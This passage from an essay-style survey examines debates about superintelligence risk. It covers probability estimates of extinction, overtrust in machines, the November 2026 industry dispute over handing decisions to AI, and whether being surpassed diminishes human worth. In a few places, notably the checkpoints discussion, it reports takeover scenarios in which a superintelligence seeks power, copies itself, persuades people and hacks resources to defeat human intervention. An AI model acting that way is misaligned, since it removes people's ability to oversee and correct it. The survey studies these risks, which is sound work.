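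The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and multiplying them magnifies any disagreement. The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The method is good at making a confident optimist say where the confidence comes from.

### What the critics said

Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, thinks the paper makes safe goals look harder to achieve than they are. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't usually try to exterminate one another. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. To show that AI would destroy us, the paper would have to show that seeking power at humanity's expense is the best way to achieve most of the goals an AI might have, all things considered. Svarc finds no argument for this much stronger claim.

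Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were only giving reasons to think safe goals less likely, not proving them impossible. They added that countries deter one another because they can do comparable damage, and that we might have no way to deter a superintelligence. This is a good answer to the comparison with countries, but not to the point about the father, because an AI that had enough power for its purposes wouldn't need deterring. They accepted that it is unsettled how strong the argument from power-seeking is, and suggested that it would be stronger if people treated AI badly.

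Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that rapid automation might put so many people out of work that they would demand a ban. Cappelen and colleagues answered that angry workers have usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, with exceptions such as New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own gas. They added that unrest in one country would do little to change policy in another.

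The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. For example, many rival superintelligences might restrain one another, even if none of them cared about us. The traditional method, which multiplies the probabilities of the premises in an argument for destruction, gives only a lower bound, because it leaves out other ways we could be destroyed. Dung recommends using both. A lower bound of 33 percent, from five premises at 80 percent each, would contradict an upper bound of 6.25 percent, so comparing the two is a useful check.

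Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their estimate of the risk is an upper bound but doubted that it is far too high. They compared their reasoning to listing the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, a list that would probably include the real one. But we know from experience why people miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilization deal with superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues were also willing to add rival AIs as a fifth way to survive. If the rivals bargained and some of them were on our side, humanity might keep a share of the world's resources, but if they fought, we might be left with nothing.

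Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, showed how much the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The best tool for overseeing AI may be other AI that we can trust. If safe goals have already proved unattainable, we lose that tool, and the chance that oversight works might be 25 percent instead of 50. The risk then rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. The formula already uses the chance that oversight works after the other failures, so it isn't mistaken, but someone can easily put the wrong number into it. Unknown ways to survive lower the estimate. One with an even chance of working cuts the risk from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, and four cut it to 0.39 percent.

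### How small a chance is worth worrying about

Someone who finds all these estimates too high may still think the fear is fitting. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, roughly the number killed in the Second World War. Lowering the chance to 0.9 percent would save eight million lives on average. People insure their houses against fire although the chance of one in any year is well under 1 percent, and few would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

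The argument doesn't require a precise probability. Grossi thinks we can't give one, because we don't know what we have left out. Even his lowest figure, 0.39 percent, would mean about 31 million expected deaths. A critic who considers the expected loss unimportant has to argue that the chance is very small, not just that it is unknown.

But the same reasoning seems to work for absurdly small chances. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill 10^30 people in another universe. You give this a probability of one in 10^15. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10^15 deaths on average, over 100,000 times the number of people alive, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. A person who reasoned this way would base every decision on the most extreme story. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom wrote a dialogue about it.

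This is a serious objection to anyone who says that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction outweighs everything else because trillions of people might live in the future. Such a tiny probability can't rest on evidence, and equally speculative possibilities point the other way, such as AI preventing a plague that would otherwise have killed everyone. The objection has little force against the 1 percent example, which counts only people now alive and uses the kind of probability that engineers and insurers deal with. It has none against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is the likely result of building superintelligence. The dispute therefore depends on whether the premises are plausible enough to keep the probability of extinction well above the level at which opposite speculations count equally.

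Even if the risk is substantial, it may be unclear when to stop developing AI. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If each of 1,000 new AI systems adds a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe, together they create a risk of about 9.5 percent. But each looks like a small gamble with large benefits, so a government that considers them one at a time may approve them all.

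Cappelen and colleagues answered that each year of development also makes further development harder to prevent, because people come to depend on AI, and that a good decision-maker would take this into account. At some point the total risk must cross any limit we set, even if nobody can tell exactly when. That is true, but it doesn't help much with Vredenburgh's problem, since the official looking at system number 412 still has no particular reason to refuse it.

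## The view that the danger lies in people and in machines trusted too far

Some critics think the argument that superior machines would endanger humanity gets the danger wrong. In that argument, the machines take power from people who resist. The critics instead expect people to give power away, often to machines that aren't very clever, or to use machines against one another, neither of which requires a superintelligence.

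In 1964 the psychologist Ulric Neisser feared machines that don't think like people more than machines that do. As Burck reported, Neisser found that every existing or proposed program lacked three features of human thought, which develops as a person grows, is bound up with feelings, and serves many motives at once. A computer worked only on the problem it was given. Neisser thought this did no harm in technical work, where people can easily say what counts as a good answer, but they can't easily do so for a moral or military decision. We also expect a human official to do the right thing when something unexpected happens, but a computer could handle only what its programmer had anticipated.

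David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in the journal Science, worried more about the people using the machines. They thought people already liked to escape responsibility and computers made this easier. Because a computer gives a neat answer without hesitating, people may skip the value judgments and mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Even scientists who knew a computer's limits might come to trust it with all their problems because it was so useful on narrow ones.

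Burck answered that Johnson and Kobler assumed people would take the worst possible course, and that the warnings showed people were unlikely to overlook the problem. This reply is weak because people can ignore a warning they have heard. The US Surgeon General warned Americans about cigarettes the same year, and tens of millions kept smoking.

### Giving authority to machines that don't deserve it

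The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had seen how readily people trust a machine. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that programs like this could treat patients.

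In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, because those tasks call for wisdom and an understanding of human life that comes from living one. He also described large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them, though the organizations that owned them could no longer manage without them. In his account of the secret bombing of Cambodia, Pentagon computers turned true reports into false ones, and high officials believed the printouts.

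Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that computers could match human intelligence, feared that people would lower themselves to the computer's level. He wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* that the risk was not superintelligent computers but "subintelligent human beings". For instance, a school that uses a computer to grade essays may start teaching the kind of essay a computer can grade.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that a dishwasher works well because engineers put it in a box where a few simple movements are enough, not because it is clever. In his view, people increasingly arrange warehouses, roads and offices to suit machines in the same way, and they may end up adjusting their own behavior too.

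Daniel Dennett argued in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015) that the real danger is that people will give clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. He considered the alarm about superintelligence a distraction, because the machines that worried him already existed.

### What changes when the machines are competent

Burck objected that better machines would make the fear of abdication academic. His objection applies to both Neisser and Dennett, since their complaint is that the machines aren't good enough. Dennett more or less accepted it. He wrote that if IBM's Watson turned out to diagnose patients better than human experts, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results. The danger he described therefore shrinks as machines improve, but it hasn't gone away. It is still easy to trust a model too far when it can prove famous theorems but sometimes misreads a simple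 picture.

Competence also makes machines harder to supervise. Suppose a machine makes one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions, and a clerk has to approve 200 a day. The clerk will see a serious mistake about once every ten weeks, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the first one. People also lose skills they seldom use. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

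Weizenbaum's argument is different, because he thought some decisions belonged to people however good the machine was. This view has some merit, since most people would not let a panel of experts choose their government, even if the experts would choose better. But results matter too. If a machine made better decisions about emergency surgery, leaving those decisions to people would mean that some patients died because of a principle held by others.

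How well Burck's objection works depends on the decision. It works well for landing a plane, because everyone on board wants to land safely, so whoever lands planes best should do it. It works poorly when a town decides whether to build a highway through a park, because the residents are partly deciding what they want. A more intelligent machine might predict the road's effects much better than they can, but that doesn't entitle it to choose for them.

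Burck also counted on competition to keep companies from letting machines do their thinking. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published under his own name, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, showed how competition could do the reverse. He imagined a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than any competitor that still relies on people. Human managers only slow the firm down, so its owners have a strong reason to leave decisions to the AI systems. If this happens across the economy, people lose their power over commerce, and later perhaps over politics, without anybody seizing it. Burck's reply holds only while people have better judgment than the machines.

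The essay's title is Ball's name for a belief he thinks most of the AI industry shares, that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that, according to Ball, people in the industry agree because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

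The danger that people will hand control to machines can grow as machines improve, so it is a poor substitute for the fear of superior machines. It is better understood as another way to lose control. If people stop resisting, the argument for a takeover no longer needs the premise that machines can overcome human resistance. But someone who thinks this would be disastrous still needs a reason to expect the machines to use their power badly, or a reason to mind even if they use it well.

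### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Floridi called the worry about superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", as Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* recounts. He also said in 2016 that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering such a thing, a claim that was easier to defend then than it is now. The complaint about distraction became much more common after ChatGPT. In a June 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru went further and called talk of extinction a diversion, spread by the same people who were funding AI companies.

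Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this complaint as the Distraction Argument, one of three arguments they analyzed in a March 2026 paper in Ethics and Information Technology. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. He therefore has a stake in the result, though readers can check the reasoning themselves.

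The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer attention toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues found the argument largely unsupported. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before AI, and the tobacco and energy companies did it by playing dangers down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes. Attention isn't a fixed quantity, and worrying about one danger from AI may lead people to look for others. They accepted that some distraction is possible. For example,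 someone who worries about biased decisions may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made a more recent version of the charge after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support. One paper defined intelligent machines as sentient, and another stipulated that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. They concluded that such speculation harms efforts to regulate AI now. The examples are embarrassing, but a review of papers can't show how those papers affected regulators. The review also left out books, where Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky made much of their case.

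In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

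The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, compared with the control group.

| View of AI's immediate harms | First test | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
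| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some would look true by luck. After the adjustment, the fall just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. The only clear effect in the table is the rise of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction. In every group of the third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

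These experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or misinformation, at least in the short run. But Gebru and the editors of Nature were also complaining about what governments and companies do. A person can rate both dangers as very serious, but a parliament has limited time to debate them. The experiments can't rule out that kind of distraction, though the critics have offered little evidence that it happens.

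### Human frailty and the chance to stop

The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed, the Argument from Human Frailty, is the closest to the view that the danger lies in people. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, malice or gullibility.
2. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
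3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If so, they needn't spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Real cases support the first premise. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system had no wish to hurt anyone, but a person with bad intentions could have used it to do so.

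Swoboda and colleagues agreed that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they rejected the conclusion. Researchers might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call this lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every technological accident would be due to human failings, and the premise would be uninformative. People may also be unable to improve enough, or may get only one chance with a superintelligence. Someone also has to study the disasters that human failings could lead to in order to know which failings matter most.

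Road safety suggests the same answer. Human error plays a part in most car crashes, so in a sense the danger lies in drivers. Engineers fitted seat belts and airbags anyway, because they knew drivers would keep making mistakes.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is more hopeful about people. Its premises are that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that people could step in at each one. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker advised against building a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues added that a superintelligence would want to preserve us while it depended on us for power and chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen.

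Swoboda and colleagues thought checkpoints after the machine exists were nearly worthless, because a superintelligence could copy itself, persuade people to help it and hack into whatever people tried to keep from it. This follows fairly easily from the definition of a superintelligence. The argument is less convincing for the first dangerous system, which might be much weaker and get caught.

They saw more promise in the decision whether to build the machine. But people would have to recognize the danger in advance and then cooperate, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. OpenAI has since been a small exception. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but a temporary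 pause by one company is far from a pause by all of them.

The argument also shows only that people *could* step in. Johnson and Kobler argued that they might not want to. If giving up a little control at each of the five checkpoints brings cheaper goods or better medicine, people may let the machine pass every one.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on November 25 that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Their reasoning resembles Dennett's about doctors. They think that once an AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide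 becomes irrational or even unethical.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't want this, but he thought superintelligence was now unstoppable and that the likely alternative was everyone dying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes much of his post. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thought the same argument applied to government by AI. This answers Burck directly, because Amodei would keep people in charge of government even if a machine governed better.

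He distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he was happy for AI to do. But he also wanted limits on some tasks, including building new AI models without adequate human supervision (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

The distinction is sensible, but enough tasks together can amount to governing. A system that sets bail for every defendant in the country, rather than for just one, comes close to making policy. Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are hard to place on either side. According to Mills, he said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He had also said that in many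 cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports him saying that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human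 abilities improved. They argued that people might lose control of even a system with exactly the right goals if they could no longer understand it.

All three men officially oppose a handover, while their companies compete to build the systems that would make one possible. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent machines, and that not building them is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would start by asking the public whether it wanted such machines at all. Both criticisms are stronger than those the executives made of each other. If Ball is right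 about competition, a company's sincere wish to keep people in control won't help much once its customers and rivals have stopped caring.

Governments could in principle change the terms of the competition for everyone. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that AI might outpace people's ability to oversee it, though this remained "highly uncertain". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out what he wanted from an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to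 report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and AI to be kept out of the hands of "bad actors".

The last demand exists because human control is not enough if the wrong people have it. Burnham wanted elected governments to shape AI's future. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He said he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which he expected to take years to set up.

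## The view that being surpassed is itself a loss

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951, Alan Turing said that we would feel greatly humbled as a species by machines far more intelligent than we are, even if we kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

Turing pointed out that pigs or rats could in theory humiliate us in the same way, by becoming cleverer than people. We don't worry about this because we have lived beside them for so long without their becoming much cleverer. He considered machines a closer danger because, if they surpassed us at all, they would almost certainly do it within a thousand years, which he thought was soon enough to cause anxiety.

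Turing said that talks on this subject customarily ended with a grain of comfort, such as the claim that no machine could ever write good English or smoke a pipe, but that he had no such comfort to offer. Jones found that other speakers in the same series as Turing repeatedly assured listeners that computers don't think for themselves.

Turing had already discussed this feeling in 1950, under the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to be possible. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to show that they are *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their "commanding position". He suggested they seek consolation in the transmigration of souls. He was right not to treat a wish as evidence about machines, but the loss could still be real. A man who says his wife can't be leaving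 him because it would be too dreadful is reasoning badly, but he would still have good reason to be sad if she left.

### Pride and rivalry

In his 1962 paper on attitudes toward intelligent machines, Paul Armer quoted a letter from someone who disliked the phrase "thinking machine" but would accept "problem solver", because then "I'd still be the boss". Both phrases could describe a machine that does the same work, so the writer seems to have cared less about what the computer could do than about who gave the orders. Staying in charge might be enough for someone like this, since many bosses employ people cleverer than themselves and don't feel diminished. Turing expected that staying in charge wouldn't be enough for most people.

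In *Computer as Rorschach* (1980), the sociologist Sherry Turkle described interviews in which she raised the possibility of computers working as psychotherapists, judges or physicians. Many people reacted so strongly that they surprised themselves. Some denied that intelligent computers could exist outside science fiction, then added that such things might be possible but "ought not be allowed to happen". Turkle thought these people had a stake in keeping a clear line between the human and the artificial.

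The historian Bruce Mazlish tried to explain that stake in his essay "The Fourth Discontinuity" (1967). Sigmund Freud had said that science wounded human vanity three times. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't the center of the universe, Darwin showed that people are animals, and Freud himself showed that we don't fully know our own minds. Mazlish added a fourth wound, the discovery that no sharp break separates people from machines, since the same concepts help explain both brains and computers. He thought people were too proud to accept this, and that their pride explained much of the distrust of technology.

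Mazlish later expanded the essay into a book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*. According to Publishers Weekly, he predicted that robots might become a new species and that people would grow ever more mechanical and turn into something like a new species too, *Homo comboticus*. Kirkus Reviews found the book interesting but ultimately unconvincing.

It is some comfort that most people have gotten over Copernicus. But the earlier wounds to human pride were different, because they didn't involve being surpassed. Learning that we are related to apes didn't mean that apes were more intelligent than us. A person could accept Mazlish's view that brains and machines are continuous and still hate being less intelligent than a machine.

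### Hofstadter's fear

Douglas Hofstadter has always believed that brains are physical systems and that a computer could in principle do what they do. But he thought human-level machines were hundreds of years away.

In May 2014 Hofstadter told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, was there and later asked him why. One reason was EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote music in the style of the great composers. Hofstadter had once asked an audience at the Eastman School of Music, which included teachers of theory and composition, to tell a little-known Chopin mazurka from one by EMI. Many of them took EMI's piece for the real Chopin.

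EMI frightened him because it seemed so simple. If a small chip could produce what he most admired in Chopin, then perhaps human depth was only a bag of tricks. He also feared that computers would pass us before we knew it and that people would become "relics". These two fears are easy to confuse, but a simple program that merely equaled Chopin would confirm only the first. The second would come true only if machines became better than people, however simple or complicated the machines were.

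The fear about simplicity has a fairly good answer. EMI analyzed and recombined scores the composer had already written, so it could not have sounded like Chopin without Chopin's own music. And a beautiful mazurka is no less beautiful if the trick behind it turns out to be simple. Most listeners never had a theory about where beauty comes from, though losing one would be painful for Hofstadter, who spent his life on his.

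By 2023 Hofstadter's fear that humans would become relics had grown much worse. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he called the progress of language models terrifying and said he thought about it practically every day. He wasn't sure whether the machines would destroy humanity. If they didn't, he expected them to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He said he felt "diminished" and "extremely inferior", and almost felt that people would deserve to be eclipsed, because we forget and confuse things all the time.

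He also said that it might be all right to hand the baton to our successors over hundreds of years. He minded being surpassed partly because it was happening within a few years, to people who had built their lives assuming it wouldn't happen.

### Does human worth depend on being the most intelligent?

Hofstadter's feeling that we might deserve to be eclipsed suggests an argument, though he didn't put it this way:

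1. Human worth depends on people being the most intelligent beings known.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. So human worth will fall.

Those who think no machine can be our superior reject the second premise. The first is much easier to reject, because hardly anyone applies it to other people. If a hospital gave its last bed to whichever patient had the higher IQ, it would cause a scandal. Most of us have met people far more intelligent than we are and may have envied them, but we didn't conclude that our lives mattered less than theirs.

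Someone could reply that worth belongs to humanity as a whole, which has earned it by being the cleverest species, and that every person gets an equal share. This is very hard to believe, because it implies that detecting signals from a much more intelligent civilization a thousand light-years away would make every baby on Earth worth less.

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known alternative in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes price from dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, and Kant included skill and diligence at work among such things. Beings who can govern themselves by moral principles have dignity, which means that no equivalent can replace them. A program that does an accountant's work for a few cents lowers the price of accounting, which may be a disaster for the accountant, but it doesn't reduce the accountant's dignity.

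In a 1755 book on astronomy, Kant speculated that the inhabitants of Saturn might be so intelligent that Newton would look like an ape to them. Nothing in his later ethics would make Newton worth any less for that. Dignity in that ethics depends on being able to govern oneself morally, and exceeding this standard doesn't bring more dignity, just as a 60-year-old doesn't get more votes than a 20-year-old. A machine that met the standard would have dignity too, without reducing ours.

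Kant's account has a well-known difficulty with newborn babies and people with severe dementia, who can't govern themselves by principles. Many philosophers who believe in equal worth therefore base it on something else, such as the ability to suffer, which makes it even less likely that a clever machine could reduce a person's worth.

The argument is harder to dismiss when it comes to animals. Many people justify eating pigs partly on the ground that pigs aren't intelligent enough to matter as people do. Anyone who relies on this has reason to be uneasy, because the same reasoning could be used to justify a superior machine's treatment of us. If they answer that people are above the threshold and pigs below it, they have to explain why the threshold lies there and not a little above us. Samuel Butler's comparison of future humans with livestock is unpleasant partly because we know how we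 treat livestock.

### Looking for worth outside intelligence

Others have tried to base human worth on something machines can't match. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes how people threatened by automation and the hydrogen bomb began to look for the essence of humanity in feelings rather than intelligence.

Nautilus' *The Inventor of the Thinking Machine Didn’t Worry. Neither Should You* (2026) argues the same way. In it, a philosophy teacher at a small college responds to students who ask what people are for if AI can write, compose and keep them company. In 1642 the 19-year-old Blaise Pascal invented a calculating machine to help his father with tax figures. The essay argues that he didn't feel diminished by it, because he thought the heart, which desires, fears and loves, was the foundation of human life.

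The essay then turns to Martin Buber's *I and Thou*, which distinguishes between treating something as an It, to be described or used, and meeting someone as a Thou. Music by a person can be a meeting with that person even if we don't know their name. AI music can sound exactly the same, but there is nobody to meet. The writer compares this to mistaking a stranger's accidental wave for a greeting, which feels like contact but isn't.

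This is a good answer to the students, because it explains why a friend's letter matters even when a machine could write a better one. It is less useful when people care only about the result. A patient with cancer wants the drug that works and doesn't much mind whether a person or a machine developed it. The answer also depends on machines not being conscious, so it would need revising if they became conscious. Buber himself thought that a person could have an I-Thou relation even with a tree.

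Pascal is an odd ally for this view, too. He also wrote that man is a reed, the weakest thing in nature, but a *thinking* reed, and that all our dignity consists in thought. He meant that the universe can crush us, but we know that we are dying and the universe doesn't. In that passage, our dignity depends on our thinking at all, and a machine that thinks better doesn't take this away.

The argument about worth therefore fails, but a more modest one is sound. Some people value humanity's place as the most intelligent species, and they will lose something they value if machines surpass us. A boxer who loses a championship likewise loses something, though he is worth as much as before. It is less clear how much this should bother the rest of us, since we never held humanity's place individually and shared in it only as fans share in a boxer's title.

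### Achievement, usefulness and a say

A more serious version of the fear is that superior machines would make it harder for people to meet their needs to achieve things, to be useful to others and to have a say in their own future. This version does not depend on whether humans rank above machines.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, consider achievement a key part of what makes work meaningful. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement roughly as a difficult process that competently brings about some product. A doctor might spend ten years learning to read X-rays, then end up approving the answers of a program that reads them better. The patients benefit, but the doctor no longer does the difficult part, so nobody quite deserves praise for the result. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap. They compare it with the responsibility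 gap that may appear when a self-driving car kills someone and nobody quite deserves the blame.

In a reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but objects that the claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. It matters whether automation takes away *some* achievements or leaves people with fewer overall. Photography ruined many portrait painters, but it also created photographers. Today a person who leaves routine programming to AI may finish a project that used to take a team. This reply is strong as long as people still do the difficult parts of the new work. If machines surpass us at nearly all intellectual tasks, they will do those parts better too, and the reply will become weaker.

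An act can be an achievement even if something else could do the job better. A helicopter landed on the summit of Mount Everest in 2005, and people still climb it, though they can't claim that anybody needs them to.

Being needed is harder to preserve, because usefulness at work often depends on doing the job at least as well as the alternative. If a machine read X-rays better, a doctor who insisted on reading them unaided in order to achieve something would be harming patients. Being needed at home mostly doesn't depend on such comparisons, since a child generally wants their own father even if another would be more patient and better informed. But people who have lost a job they were good at seldom find it enough to hear that their family loves them.

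People's say in the future doesn't depend on intelligence in the same way. People can vote even though experts know more than they do, and a country could keep it that way however clever its machines became. But people could still lose their say indirectly, if machines made them less useful. Rulers have often listened to ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could do all the work, people's say would depend much more on laws and on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

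### Chess after 1997

Chess provides the longest record of what happens when a machine becomes better than everyone. Deep Blue won narrowly in 1997, but in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game, and soon a phone could play better than any grandmaster.

People kept playing and watching chess. Chess.com, which opened in 2007, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. The New York Times reported that people watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch between March and August 2020, four times as much as in the six months before. Far fewer people watch computer chess championships, though the play is much stronger.

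The membership figures include everyone who ever opened an account, and the boom owed a great deal to cheap internet access and the pandemic, so they don't show that losing to computers was good for chess. But chess plainly hasn't shrunk, as it should have if being surpassed destroyed the value of an activity.

Players and spectators evidently care that a person finds the moves, which is why tournaments search players for hidden devices. By contrast, the international federation for correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other moves over weeks or months, lets players consult computers. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, and the game has become a contest in managing software, though some people still enjoy it.

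Nobody needed Kasparov's moves for anything except chess, however, so a machine that found better ones didn't put him out of a job. His case is reassuring about achievement, but we can learn very little from it about the doctor.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles when he lost to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI had, in a sense, meant that his whole world was collapsing, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as a kind of art, and thought that people had lost much of their awe at originality since AI arrived.

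Lee's retirement is the clearest case of someone giving up an activity because a machine did it better, though AlphaGo may not have been the only reason. He had said in 2013 that he planned to retire within three years. He was also in a dispute with the Korean Go association, and younger players had overtaken him. Still, there is no good reason to doubt his account of how the defeat felt.

Most other professionals kept playing, and many got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but rose markedly after programs like AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. This conflicts with Lee's impression that originality was disappearing,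 although a move that is new in a human game can still come from a computer.

So a practice can keep its value for most people in it and lose it for someone at the very top. Lee had wanted to be the best and to discover what nobody else could, and a stronger machine defeats both aims. An amateur can still spend an absorbing evening playing, and a professional can still try to beat other professionals. Nobody could show that Lee was wrong to care about his aims, but few people in any field are in his position, because few were ever close to being the best.

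### What is left for mathematicians

Mathematics is a harder test than either game, because people want the theorems as well as the pleasure of proving them. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, they used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that few of them seriously doubted the result. They wanted to understand why four colors were enough, and the computer's check didn't explain that. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that producing theorems was only part of it.

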